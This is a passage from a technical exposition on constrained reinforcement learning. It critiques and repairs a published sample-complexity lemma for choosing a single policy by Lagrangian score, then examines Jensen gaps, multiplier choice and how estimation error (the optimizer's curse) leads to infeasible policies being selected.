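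It matters whether we average the episode costs before or after computing the penalty. Suppose a policy's episode cost is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the limit is 0.5. Its expected cost is exactly at the limit, so its true penalty is zero. If we average the costs first, the estimated penalty is about 0.02λ̄ on average with 100 episodes and 0.002λ̄ with 10,000, so the error shrinks toward zero. If we compute a penalty for each episode and then average, about half the episodes exceed the limit by 0.5, and the average penalty approaches 0.25λ̄ as we add episodes. Hoeffding's bound shows that the average of the Zs is close to its expected value, but that expected value includes this error.

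Other papers describe the same mismatch. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a nonlinear objective applied to a policy's expected behaviour differs from the expected value of that objective over a finite batch of episodes. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) adds that, for a continuous objective, the second value approaches the first as the batch grows. Here, L̂₊ uses one batch of n episodes, while the proof uses n batches of one episode each.

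Even without the positive part, the maximum over constraints would break the proof because it is also biased upward. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows this for two sample means using Jensen's inequality. An average of n copies of a random variable, by contrast, is an unbiased estimate of that variable's expected value.

The formula also doesn't contain the number of constraints, m, which is suspicious. Suppose a policy has m independent costs, each 0 or H with equal probability, and every limit is H/2. If m is many times 2ⁿ, some cost will almost certainly equal H in all n episodes. The estimated worst excess is then H/2, but the true one is zero. So the lemma can't hold for every m, although this counterexample requires impractically many constraints.

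For the ordinary Lagrangian at fixed multipliers, the published argument would have been correct, since that score *is* an average of per-episode scores.

### Repairing the lemma

The problem can be fixed by bounding each average separately before taking the maximum and the positive part. Eaton and colleagues already use this order for their summed version.

1. Let a = ε/(1 + λ̄). There are m + 1 averages for each of T iterates, one reward and m costs. By Hoeffding's bound, each is off by more than a with probability at most 2e^(−2na²/H²).
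2. By the union bound, all (m + 1)T averages are within a of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that 2(m + 1)T e^(−2na²/H²) ≤ δ.
3. If no cost is off by more than a, the largest excess isn't either, because raising or lowering every entry in a list by at most a moves its maximum by at most a. Cutting off negative values can't increase the error.
4. The reward then contributes an error of at most a and the penalty at most λ̄a, which add up to (1 + λ̄)a = ε.

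Solving step 2 for n gives

n ≥ (1 + λ̄)² H² ln(2(m + 1)T/δ) / (2ε²).

The new logarithm is larger because it includes the number of constraints. The factor in front is smaller because only the cost varies, and its range is H. The published proof uses the full range of possible violations, up to 2H, to allow for any limit between −H and H, but the limit is a known constant and adds no noise.

The published n is therefore still sufficient whenever

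((1 + 2λ̄)/(1 + λ̄))² ≥ ln(2(m + 1)T/δ) / ln(2T/δ).

With 100 iterates, four constraints and δ = 0.05, this holds for every λ̄ above about 0.10. At λ̄ = 10, it holds even with three billion constraints. So although the lemma's proof is incorrect, its conclusion still holds in practically every case of interest.

The table uses the same T, m and δ, with ε = 0.1H.

| λ̄ | Accuracy needed in each average | Published n per iterate | Repaired n per iterate |
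|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1H | 415 | 496 |
| 1 | 0.05H | 3,733 | 1,981 |
| 10 | 0.0091H | about 183,000 | about 60,000 |
| 100 | 0.00099H | about 16.8 million | about 5.1 million |

At λ̄ = 0 the costs drop out of the score, so the published figure is correct and the repaired one is slightly larger than necessary. At λ̄ = 10, the repaired bound requires 6 million episodes in total, and the resulting 2ε guarantee is still a fifth of the whole reward range. Most of those episodes are needed because the multiplier magnifies every cost error tenfold.

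The repair works with any method whose bounds hold for all the averages at once, so tighter bounds would reduce the number of episodes needed. If every total has a standard deviation of 0.3H, a good betting bound requires about 22,000 episodes per iterate, by a large-sample approximation.

In their experiment, Sengupta and colleagues ran 20 evaluation episodes for each of 20 policies and picked the iterate with the highest average return. Under the lemma, with four constraints and 95% confidence, 20 episodes give ε = 0.46(1 + λ̄)H. Even with a multiplier of 2, ε exceeds the range of rewards, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a choice made from so few episodes, though the choice may still have been a good one.

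Bounding the averages separately also means that λ̄ doesn't have to be fixed before the evaluation episodes run, as it is in the lemma. The high-probability event in the repaired version concerns only the averages, so the error is at most (1 + λ)a for every λ at once. An evaluator can therefore try several multipliers after seeing the estimates, and can reuse the regulator's episodes from training even though they helped to determine λ̄.

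### The Jensen gap measures error cancellation

No number of episodes reduces J. Expected rewards average out exactly in a mixture, so only the penalties are left:

J = λ̄ × (average of the iterates' worst violations − worst violation of the mixture).

The first quantity counts every violation in full, while the second allows cancellation. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* calls totals of these two kinds strong and weak regret, respectively.

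An even mixture of A and B scores 0.5, while the average of their separate scores is (1 − 0.5λ̄ + 0)/2, or 0.5 − 0.25λ̄. The difference, J, is therefore 0.25λ̄. In the running example's actual run of 100 rounds, the violations total 26 when counted in full and 2 after cancellation, a difference of 0.24 per round. With λ̄ at about 1.03, J is 1.03 × 0.24, or 0.247. The theorem then permits a shortfall of half the mixture's reward, even with perfect estimates and nearly perfect training.

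Sengupta and colleagues argue that the gap should be smaller than the worst case because L₊ is piecewise linear, but this doesn't follow. In the running example, L₊ consists of two straight lines that meet at a kink. The kink is at the limit, where the mixtures from constrained training also lie. With one constraint and costs between 0 and 1, no set of iterates can produce a gap larger than 0.25λ̄.

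They also offer the intuition that a good single iterate must exist because a violation can no longer be negative, so the constraint can hold on average only if it holds on most iterates. This reasoning applies to the average of the iterates' violations, which is 0.26 in the running example. The theorem's assumption, however, concerns the violation of the average mixture, which is 0.02.

J can overstate the loss. At λ̄ = 1, A scores 0.5, the same as the best mixture, so nothing is lost although J is 0.25. At λ̄ = 2, both policies score 0 and the loss of 0.5 equals J. At λ̄ = 10, J is 2.5 but the loss is still 0.5, because B scores 0 at every multiplier. In the earlier example with danger on the left and right, however, there is a loss at every multiplier. If the two rewards are equal, each policy scores 0.9λ̄ less than their even mixture.

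An evaluator can avoid J altogether by measuring the loss. Averaging the estimates over all iterates gives an estimated score for D̄, which under the repaired lemma is also within ε of the truth. The shortfall from L\* is then at most

ν + 2ε + (L̂₊(D̄, λ̄) − L̂₊(D\*, λ̄)).

The difference in brackets comes from episodes that have already run. In the running example, it would be about 0.5 instead of 2.5 at λ̄ = 10.

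### Which game did training play?

The theorem assumes that D̄ is nearly the best mixture for L₊ at λ̄. Sengupta and colleagues refer to earlier work for this, including the proof by Eaton and colleagues, in which the learner responds to the positive-part score itself. The warehouse learner responded to the ordinary Lagrangian. The assumption turns out to hold there too, with the same ν, if λ̄ stands for the sum of the average multipliers:

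1. For any mixture D, L₊ at that summed price is at most the ordinary Lagrangian at the separate prices, because no single excess is larger than [g(D)]₊.
2. By the guarantee for ordinary training, that ordinary Lagrangian is at most ν above D̄'s, whichever multipliers we use for D̄.
3. Putting the whole cap on D̄'s worst violation, or setting all multipliers to zero if it has none, turns D̄'s ordinary Lagrangian into L₊(D̄, Λ). This is at most L₊(D̄, λ̄), since the cap is at least as high as λ̄.

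So the theorem does apply to ordinary training, but J can be large, because the learner keeps returning extreme policies.

If the learner responds to L₊ instead, J is unnecessary. Suppose each Dₜ is nearly the best reply to λₜ under L₊. The score is linear in λ, so any fixed D scores at λ̄ exactly its average over the multipliers λₜ. The iterates do at least as well against those multipliers, up to the learner's error. By the regulator's low regret, they would do nearly as well against λ̄. Therefore

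L₊(D, λ̄) ≤ (1/T) Σₜ L₊(Dₜ, λ̄) + ν for every D.

Eaton and colleagues prove this inequality while proving their result about the mixture. If D is the best mixture at λ̄, the inequality implies that the average iterate scores at least L\* − ν. The best iterate therefore does too, and the theorem's shortfall falls to ν + 2ε. If D = D̄, the inequality implies that J is at most ν.

In the running example with L₊ and the same starting multiplier and step size, the learner again picks A until the multiplier reaches 1.2. The best response under L₊ is then the even mixture, because exceeding the limit now adds more penalty than reward and staying below it brings no bonus. The even mixture's violation is zero, so the multiplier stays at 1.2. After 100 rounds, the list holds four copies of A and 96 of the even mixture, λ̄ is 1.17 and J is exactly zero. The rule picks the even mixture, which scores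 0.5 compared with 0.415 for A.

### When the learner's reply is itself a mixture

This solution requires the learner to maximise L₊, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can't do directly because L₊ is not a sum of per-step rewards. Sengupta and colleagues replace L₊ with its linear approximation at the current policy, which an ordinary algorithm can maximise, and state that a near-optimal solution of this single linear problem is a near-best reply. The running example contradicts this claim. At λ = 1.2 with A as the current policy, the approximation is reward minus 1.2 times cost. Its exact maximiser is B, which scores 0 under L₊, while the best reply scores 0.5.

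Their full procedure is better than that claim because it uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which solves a series of such linear problems and averages the answers with shrinking weights. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* uses the method for a similar reason, since its modified Lagrangian also leaves the learner with a problem that is no longer an ordinary one. Starting from A, the share of A in the average goes 0, 0.67, 0.33, 0.6, 0.4, 0.57, 0.43 and approaches one half. The standard Frank–Wolfe proof doesn't guarantee such convergence for L₊ in general, because it requires a smooth objective and L₊ has a kink exactly where the best reply tends to lie.

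The answer is then an average of policies, but the theorem's last claim is that some single policy π\* among the members of D\* meets the same bound as D\*. The proof of this claim has a gap. It sets L₊(D\*, λ̄) equal to the average of its members' scores, which would be correct if L₊ were linear. Because L₊ is concave, the average can be lower than L₊(D\*, λ̄) but not higher, so the proof doesn't establish that any member scores as high as D\*. In the run just described, ν is 0.0034 and J is zero, so apart from sampling error the theorem implies that a single policy scores at least 0.4966. The members of the winning mixture, A and B, score 0.415 and 0.

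The claim holds if D\* is already a single policy, but then it adds nothing. Ordinary training satisfies this condition because each round's learner returns one policy. The Frank–Wolfe procedure can satisfy it with a final conversion step that Sengupta and colleagues include. This step computes how often the average visits each situation and takes each action there, then builds one policy that chooses actions in those proportions. If the description of a situation includes the time step, as it does in the warehouse, the new policy has the same expected reward and costs as the average. For A and B, the new policy is the coin-flipping policy that ordinary training never saves.

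The conversion needs those frequencies for every state, which is practical when the problem is small enough to list the states in a table. In a warehouse with thousands of containers, a neural network would have to approximate them, and the resulting policy could differ in reward and costs from the average it was meant to copy. The theorem has no term for that error, so the evaluation episodes have to come from the converted policy.

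## Can the policy with the best Lagrangian value be infeasible even without noise?

Yes. Even if an evaluator knows every policy's expected reward and costs exactly, extra reward can still make up for a constraint violation in the Lagrangian value. An infeasible policy may therefore score highest even when the list contains a feasible one.

### Ties at the optimal multiplier

At λ\* = 1, the ordinary Lagrangian gives A and B the same score, 0.5, although A exceeds the limit by 0.5 and B leaves its whole allowance unused. The scores are equal because moving from B towards A adds one unit of reward per unit of cost, and the Lagrangian subtracts λ\* = 1 for each unit of cost.

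The same thing happens in any problem whose best feasible mixture contains more than one policy:

1. By strong duality, the highest Lagrangian any mixture can reach at λ\* equals the reward of the best feasible mixture. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) recalls this result for constrained reinforcement learning, on the condition that some policy is strictly within the limits.
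2. The best feasible mixture meets its limits, so its own Lagrangian is at least its reward. It therefore reaches that maximum.
3. A mixture's Lagrangian is the average of its members' Lagrangians. An average can equal the maximum only if every member does, so all the members tie.

Cotter and colleagues use the third step to prove that a mixture of m + 1 policies is enough. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be common, because the best feasible policy often has to randomise, while some deterministic policy also maximises the Lagrangian at λ\*. Finding the best feasible policy among the tied ones can be as hard as the original problem.

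Any noise in the estimates will break a tie, but so will a small change in the multiplier. In the running example, the multiplier's starting value decides whether the chosen policy is feasible. Training starts from a multiplier of 0, and after 100 rounds λ̄ is 1.026 and B wins by 0.513 to 0.487. If training started from 0.2 instead, the multiplier would end up alternating between 0.8 and 1.1, λ̄ would be 0.938, and A would win by 0.531 to 0.469.

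With several constraints, a policy can also violate one without being penalized in the Lagrangian. This happens when the best mixture meets that constraint with room to spare, because its optimal multiplier is then zero. In the warehouse experiment of Sengupta and colleagues, the multipliers for large containers and robot workload stayed near zero because the policies mostly met those limits. A saved iterate that violated one of them would be penalized very little in the ordinary Lagrangian.

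### Without the credit, A wins for longer

The positive-part Lagrangian solves this last problem because its single multiplier applies to whichever violation is worst. It also removes the credit for unused allowance, which makes the choice worse in the running example because A then scores higher than B until λ exceeds 2. At λ̄ = 1.026, the ordinary Lagrangian selects B, but the positive-part version selects A, with values of 0.487 for A and 0 for B.

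An infeasible policy beats a feasible one as long as λ is below its extra reward divided by its worst violation. For A against B, that is 1/0.5 = 2. The threshold can be much higher for a policy that is barely infeasible. A coin-flipping policy that behaves like A 51% of the time has a reward of 0.51 and a violation of 0.01, so it beats B until λ reaches 51. Someone who treats the limit as a target may well prefer that policy to B, but it is unusable if the limit is hard.

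These thresholds are consistent with the earlier result that, once λ is above λ\*, a mixture that breaks the limit scores less than the best feasible one. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* relies on the same property, known as an exact penalty, for its policy updates. The property assumes that every mixture is available, but the evaluator chooses from saved iterates, which may not include anything as good as the best feasible mixture.

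For such a list and one constraint, A's threshold is at most

λ\* + (L\* − reward of the best feasible candidate) / (A's violation),

which is 1 + 0.5/0.5 = 2. The same formula holds for any other infeasible candidate, so the threshold falls towards λ\* as the best feasible candidate improves.

Squaring the penalty would not help. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, notes that smooth penalties such as the square typically match the constrained problem only as the weight goes to infinity. With a weight of 10 on the squared violation, the best mixture of A and B still exceeds the limit by 0.05.

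### From a shortfall in score to a violation

The single-iterate theorem promises that the chosen policy D\* scores at least L\* − s at λ̄, where the shortfall s is ν + 2ε + J. It makes no statement about violations, but some algebra gives one. Writing out the score and rearranging:

[g(D\*)]₊ ≤ (R(D\*) − L\* + s) / λ̄.

When λ̄ = 0 there is no bound, because the score ignores costs. When λ̄ is positive the bound is weak, because an infeasible policy's reward may be far higher than L\*. In the running example, s is about 0.247 after 100 rounds of ordinary training, and nearly all of that is the Jensen gap J. The bound for A is then (1 − 0.5 + 0.247)/1.026, or 0.73, although no policy in the example can exceed the limit by more than 0.5.

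Duality limits how much extra reward a violation can bring. Let ‖λ\*‖₁ be the sum of the optimal multipliers. No mixture's ordinary Lagrangian at λ\* exceeds L\*, and the total charge there is at most ‖λ\*‖₁ times the worst violation. So for every policy or mixture D,

R(D) ≤ L\* + ‖λ\*‖₁ [g(D)]₊.

Putting this into the previous bound removes the reward. If λ̄ is larger than ‖λ\*‖₁,

[g(D\*)]₊ ≤ s / (λ̄ − ‖λ\*‖₁).

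The derivation needs a multiplier cap of at least ‖λ\*‖₁, so that L\* equals the reward of the best feasible mixture. This condition holds here because λ̄ can't exceed the cap. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) proves the same conversion for one constraint.

At λ̄ = 1.5, policy A has a Lagrangian value of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, which is 0.25 below L\*. Dividing this gap by λ̄ − λ\* = 1.5 − 1 gives 0.5, exactly A's violation. The bound equals A's violation at every multiplier above 1, because A ties with the best mixture at λ\*, so no tighter bound of this form is possible.

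In practice the evaluator knows only the theorem's upper bound on the shortfall. For an even split of A and B, J is 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, and the bound rises to 0.75.

Ordinary training makes the problem worse as the training error shrinks. When the optimal multiplier is unique, λ̄ moves close to it, so the denominator ends up close to zero. At λ̄ = 1.026, the theorem's shortfall of 0.247 gives a bound of about 9.5. With the starting multiplier of 0.2, λ̄ is below λ\* and the bound doesn't apply.

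The evaluator doesn't know ‖λ\*‖₁ either, but can bound it using one safe policy. If a policy π′ is within every limit by at least γ, its Lagrangian at λ\* is at least R(π′) + γ‖λ\*‖₁ and at most L\*. Therefore ‖λ\*‖₁ ≤ (L\* − R(π′))/γ. In the running example, B is 0.5 below the limit and has zero reward, so the bound is exactly 1. Replacing the unknown L\* with the highest possible reward gives a bound of 2.

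### Why the bound for mixtures looks different

By Theorem 1 of Cotter and colleagues, the guarantee for mixtures given earlier, D̄ exceeds its worst limit by at most ν / (Λ − ‖λ̄‖₁), where ‖λ̄‖₁ is the sum of the average multipliers. A smaller average multiplier makes this bound tighter, whereas the bound on D\* needs a larger one.

The difference comes from the multiplier on which each argument relies. Training ends near an equilibrium, where the regulator could gain almost nothing by switching to another multiplier. If D̄ broke a limit badly, the regulator would gain a lot by raising that limit's multiplier to the cap, so D̄ can't break it badly. This argument is stronger when λ̄ is further from the cap. No such argument applies to a single iterate. Sengupta and colleagues' theorem compares scores only at λ̄, so only the part of λ̄ above ‖λ\*‖₁ discourages a violation.

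A higher cap doesn't make the mixture's bound arbitrarily small. Cotter and colleagues show that, with their recommended step size,

ν = ρ + ΛB√(2/T),

where ρ is the learner's error and B limits the size of the excesses that drive the multiplier update. So ν grows with the cap. In the running example B is 0.5 and ρ is zero, and the step size of 0.6 is the recommended one for 100 rounds and a cap of 4.24. This gives ν = 0.3 and a violation of at most 0.3/(4.24 − 1.03), or 0.093. The mixture's actual violation is 0.02. However high the cap, the bound can't fall below B√(2/T), which is 0.071 after 100 rounds.

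### How large should the multiplier be?

The evaluator can score the iterates with a multiplier other than λ̄. The training guarantee compares D̄ with the best mixture at every multiplier up to the cap, so D̄ scores at least L\* − ν at each of them. The theorem therefore still holds with a larger λ, up to the cap, in place of λ̄. A larger λ increases the denominator of the violation bound, but it also increases the shortfall, because an error of a in each average can change a score by (1 + λ)a.

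The table uses λ\* = 1 and a = 0.01, and assumes perfect training with no Jensen gap. Achieving even this accuracy for 100 policies and one constraint takes about 45,000 episodes per policy under Hoeffding's bound.

| Multiplier used for scoring | Shortfall s | Bound on violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.042 | 0.42 |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.022 |

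The chosen policy's reward can also fall below L\* by at most the shortfall. At a multiplier of 20, the violation bound is close to its minimum of 2a, or 0.02, but the theorem guarantees a reward of only 0.08 out of a possible 0.5.

A Jensen gap J raises the bound's minimum over multipliers, because J is proportional to the multiplier. After 100 rounds of ordinary training, the iterates' average violation is 0.24 higher than the mixture's, so no multiplier can bring the bound below 0.26. The rule would in fact choose B, which has no violation, at any multiplier comfortably above 2, but the theorem's bound is too loose to show this.

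*CSPO* describes a similar dilemma during training. Penalty methods often need large coefficients to enforce the limits, but these can increase the variance of the learning signal and make policies too conservative.

Whether a penalty weight is large depends on the units. Wolf and colleagues trained a policy to explore a grid while avoiding holes. When they cut the cost of a hole from 50 to 2, they needed larger penalty weights to get similar results, and tested weights about 25 times as large. The cap of 20,000 in the warehouse experiment is therefore hard to judge without comparing it to ‖λ\*‖₁ in the same units.

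The evaluator can bound the chosen policy's violation much more simply by using the estimated violation it already has, rather than the score. If every estimated cost is within 0.01 of the true cost, the policy's true violation is at most its estimated violation plus 0.01, whatever the multiplier.

### A multiplier that never falls

In the positive-part game the regulator's exact update is

new λ = min{Λ, λ + η [g(Dₜ)]₊}.

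The violation is never negative, so λ never falls. If the learner finds exact best replies, λ soon stops rising, because every best reply is feasible once λ passes ‖λ\*‖₁. It therefore ends at most one step above ‖λ\*‖₁, which is why it stopped at 1.2 in the running example. With λ̄ at 1.17 and perfect estimates, the shortfall is only 0.0034 and the violation bound is 0.0034/0.17, or 0.02, so the conversion gives a useful answer in this case.

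It requires a learner that can return the even mixture. A learner that can return only A or B picks A for seven rounds, until the multiplier reaches 2.1, and B from the eighth round on. The average multiplier λ̄ is still 1.93 after 50 rounds, so the rule picks A even though the learner has chosen B for the last 43 rounds. The average is above 2 only from round 85 on. Scoring with the final multiplier instead of the average would remove the delay.

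Measurement noise has the opposite effect, because it pushes the multiplier up and nothing brings it down. For example, a policy that flips a fair coin between A and B is exactly at the limit. With 100 episodes per round, its estimated violation averages about 0.02, so a step size of 0.6 raises the multiplier by about 0.012 per round. Over 1,000 rounds, this adds about 12 to the multiplier and brings λ̄ to about 7, unless the cap stops it first. As the margin over λ\* grows, estimation error has a larger effect on the score.

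Sengupta and colleagues' pseudocode for the positive-part version may not use this update. It subtracts a multiple of the "constraint slacks", a term their ordinary algorithm also uses. If a slack is positive when a policy is within its limit, the multiplier will fall after rounds with such a policy. The positive-part score gives no credit for being within the limit, so the usual low-regret guarantee for that game doesn't cover the pseudocode's update without a further argument.

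### What a small average violation implies

Sengupta and colleagues remark at the end of their appendix that, since violations are never negative, a bound on their average can be used to reason about a single iterate. They don't work this out, but Markov's inequality is the natural tool. If the iterates' violations average v, at most a fraction v/c of the iterates can have a violation of c or more.

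Ordinary training doesn't control v, which counts every violation in full. In the running example, v is 0.26 after 100 rounds, so by Markov's inequality at most 52% of the iterates can exceed the limit by 0.5, and exactly 52 of the 100 do.

The positive-part game does control v. With exact costs and a starting multiplier of zero, the final multiplier is η times the sum of all violations, as long as it stays below the cap. For example, if the final multiplier is 1.2 and the step size η is 0.6, the violations sum to 2, an average of 0.02 per round over 100 rounds. At most 4% of the iterates can then exceed the limit by 0.5 or more.

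That is a fair guarantee for an iterate drawn at random, but the rule selects the one with the highest score, and infeasible policies often score high because of their reward. Suppose a list has 99 copies of B and one of A. The average violation is only 0.005, and a random draw would be feasible 99% of the time, but the rule picks A at any multiplier below 2.

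## How does estimation error lead to the choice of an infeasible policy?

An evaluator could avoid the Lagrangian's trade-offs by discarding every policy whose estimated cost is over the limit, then choosing the policy with the highest estimated reward from the rest. This stricter rule never picks an infeasible policy when the costs are exact, but it often does when they are estimated, and a longer list of candidates can make the mistake more likely.

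### The winner's estimate is too good on average

Decision analysts call the underlying effect the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The optimizer's curse* (2006). Suppose three options have the same true value, and an analyst's unbiased estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will be 0.85 too high on average, because it has the most favorable error. With 30 options, the excess is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

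The effect is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler put the average excess at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, 0.21 at two and 0.07 at three. A simulation error had made the original figures much too small. At a spacing of two standard deviations, the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time but is still disappointed on average.

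To prove this, let Vₖ be the true value of option k, V̂ₖ an unbiased estimate of Vₖ, and w the option with the highest estimate.

1. In every evaluation, V̂_w is at least as high as the estimate of the truly best option.
2. The average of V̂_w is therefore at least the average estimate of the best option, which equals that option's true value.
3. No option has a true value above that, including w.

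So E[V̂_w] ≥ maxₖ Vₖ ≥ E[V_w]. The errors don't have to be independent or normally distributed for this argument to hold. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same result from Jensen's inequality.

More data makes the excess smaller but not necessarily less frequent. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023) point out in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the chance of an over-optimistic estimate does not vanish as the sample grows. For example, if three options are equally good and their errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the highest estimate is too high unless all three errors are negative, so it is too high seven times out of eight at any sample size.

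Ordinary confidence intervals fail for the same reason, as the review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains. If 20 options are equally good, a 95% interval contains the winner's true value only 60% of the time. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) describes one corrected interval, a hybrid that accounts for the selection directly when the signal is strong and otherwise uses bounds that cover every option at once. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) criticizes this hybrid because it never quite matches the ordinary interval, even when the winner is far ahead.

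### From rewards to costs

An infeasible policy can look feasible if its cost is underestimated. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) consider candidate policies whose risk is estimated from an older, safe policy's data. They explain that the natural approach, picking the most heavily optimised candidate that still looks safe, favours candidates whose risk is underestimated. They add that some earlier methods have guarantees that hold for any fixed policy, but not once someone uses the results to choose the policy.

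Even with only one candidate, a policy that passes a check against the cost limit has an estimated cost that is too low on average. Over all possible evaluations, the estimated cost Ĉ averages to the true cost C. Passing evaluations have estimates at or below the limit and failing ones have estimates above it, so the average among the passes is lower than the overall average, C.

The same holds for the winner among many candidates if errors in cost are independent of errors in reward and of the other candidates' errors. But the cost and reward errors of a single policy may be correlated. If episodes with higher cost also tend to have higher reward, a policy whose reward is overestimated will tend to have its cost overestimated too, which offsets part of the bias.

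### Twenty policies slightly over the limit

Suppose a policy has a true cost of 0.55, the limit is 0.5, and the standard deviation of the cost per episode is 0.3. With 20 episodes, the standard error is 0.067, so the true cost is only 0.75 standard errors over the limit. By the normal approximation, the policy looks feasible about 23% of the time. When it does, its estimated cost averages 0.46, which is 0.04 below the limit.

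Now suppose all 20 candidates are infeasible in this way, and the evaluator runs separate episodes for each. The chance that at least one looks feasible is 1 − 0.772²⁰, or about 99%, and on average between four and five do. The lowest of the 20 cost estimates averages 0.42. For the policy with the lowest estimate, an ordinary 95% upper confidence bound that ignores this selection is at or above the true cost only 36% of the time.

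Correlated errors reduce this risk. Running every policy on the same random seeds usually correlates their errors, since an easy set of episodes is easy for all of them. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false pass falls from 99% to 76%. At 0.9 it is 44%, and if all the errors are identical it is 23%, the same as for one policy. The average number of false passes doesn't change, but they tend to occur together.

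The bias in the best estimate also shrinks as the errors become more correlated. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) studies this bias for models scored on a shared validation set, where it can never be negative. If every pair of normally distributed errors has correlation ρ, the bias is √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent errors. For 20 equal candidates, it falls from 1.87 standard errors at a correlation of 0 to 1.32 at 0.5 and 0.59 at 0.9.

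The errors have to be correlated, and similar policies can still have independent errors. If an evaluator runs 20 near-copies of one policy on separate episodes, each copy gets its own chance of a lucky result. Training can produce many such copies. The running example saved policy A 52 times. A's cost never varies, but if it did, A would have had 52 chances to pass.

### Violators with high rewards

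Most lists also contain some feasible policies. In a list of seven policies with a true cost of 0.45 and three with a true cost of 0.55, again with 20 separate episodes each, a feasible policy passes 77% of the time and an infeasible one 23%. If reward were unrelated to cost, the chosen policy would be a random draw from those that passed, and would be infeasible about 10% of the time.

But a constraint matters only when breaking it brings more reward. Suppose each of the three violators earns more than any feasible policy, by enough that the reward estimates rank all three above the feasible policies. An infeasible policy is then chosen if at least one violator falsely passes the check, which happens with probability 1 − 0.772³, or 54%. Adding more feasible policies does not lower this probability, since a feasible policy is chosen only if every violator fails the check.

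The table gives the probability of choosing an infeasible policy when every infeasible policy has a true cost of 0.55 and a higher reward than the feasible policies.

| Episodes per policy | One violator | Three violators | Twenty violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23% | 54% | 99% |
| 100 | 5% | 14% | 62% |
| 500 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.2% |

Choosing by the estimated positive-part Lagrangian has the same weakness. An infeasible policy that looks feasible has an estimated violation of zero, so it receives no penalty, however large the multiplier. Raising the multiplier lowers the scores of policies that look infeasible, including feasible ones whose costs were overestimated.

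### Why a choice at the limit fails half the time

In the table, an infeasible policy is rarely chosen with 500 episodes because every infeasible policy exceeds the cost limit by 0.05. The best policies often have costs much closer to the limit, since using more of the allowed cost usually makes more reward possible.

In operations research, sample average approximation means replacing the expected values in an optimisation problem with sample averages and solving the result. *Scenario Generation and Sampling Methods* (Bayraksan and Homem-de-Mello, 2016) gives a simple example. The task is to make x as small as possible while keeping it at or above the mean of a normal random variable. The true mean is 0, so the right answer is 0. The sampled problem's answer is the sample mean, which is below 0, and therefore infeasible, half the time, whatever the sample size.

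Suppose that increasing one policy parameter raises both reward and cost. The evaluator increases the parameter until the estimated cost equals the limit of 0.5. The true cost is then 0.5 minus the estimation error, so it exceeds the limit whenever the estimate is too low. If the errors are symmetric, this happens half the time, however many episodes are sampled. The average excess in those cases is 0.8 standard errors, which is 0.054 with 20 episodes and 0.0054 with 2,000.

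Lam and Qian (2019), in *Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty*, note that the difficulty may disappear if the best solution is strictly within the limit, but nobody knows beforehand whether it is. They therefore add a margin, which the next section covers.

The linear program that Cotter and colleagues use to weight the iterates can also choose an infeasible mixture when its cost estimates are noisy. If the cost limit lowers the achievable reward, the best weights put the mixture's estimated cost exactly at the limit. The true cost then exceeds the limit about half the time, and more often if the program can choose among many similar iterates, because it tends to select those whose costs were underestimated.

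A list of saved policies offers a discrete set of costs rather than a continuous range. Suppose the list contains 21 policies with true costs of 0.40, 0.41 and so on up to 0.60, and reward rises with cost. The evaluator chooses the policy with the highest reward among those that appear feasible.

| Episodes per policy | Winner infeasible, independent errors | Average excess in those cases | Winner infeasible, identical errors |
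|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93% | 0.056 | 44% |
| 200 | 50% | 0.019 | 32% |
| 2,000 | 7% | 0.010 | 7% |

The chance of choosing an infeasible policy drops quickly once the standard error is smaller than the gap between policies. Until then, using separate episodes for each policy makes this mistake much more likely than the one-half result suggests. That result assumes that every value of x uses the same sample, so neighbouring values have nearly the same error. With separate episodes, each of the ten infeasible policies has an independent error that could make it appear feasible.

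Avoiding infeasible policies may require giving up some reward. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (Kim and Jang, 2026) reports a result by Sun about deciding who is eligible for a programme when its cost has to be estimated. Sun showed that no statistical rule can guarantee both feasibility and the best achievable benefit in every case. If the budget binds exactly, the loss of benefit doesn't vanish as the sample grows.

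### What the theorems guarantee instead

Since exact feasibility is out of reach for the plain rule, the positive results are about near-feasibility. Wang and Ahmed (2007), in *Sample Average Approximation of Expected Value Constrained Stochastic Programs*, give one for a finite list of K candidates. With probability at least

1 − 2K e^(−nε²/(2σ²)),

every candidate that looks feasible is at most ε over the limit, and every candidate at least ε below the limit looks feasible. Here σ² is the largest variance of any candidate's cost. The theorem requires independent samples and costs without very heavy tails (formally, a moment generating function that is finite near zero). For 20 policies, σ = 0.3, ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, it asks for about 480 episodes each.

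That figure can be too low because the exponent in the proof comes from an approximation for small ε. For example, if a policy has a yes-or-no cost with a true rate of 1% and a limit of 5%, the chance that it looks infeasible shrinks roughly like e^(−0.041n), which is slower than the theorem's e^(−0.081n). For costs between 0 and 1, replacing σ² with 1/4 gives a version that follows from Hoeffding's bound and requires 1,337 episodes.

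Wang and Ahmed extend the result to infinitely many candidates, provided the set of candidates is closed and bounded and the cost can't change too abruptly between neighbouring candidates. The required sample size then grows with the number of dimensions.

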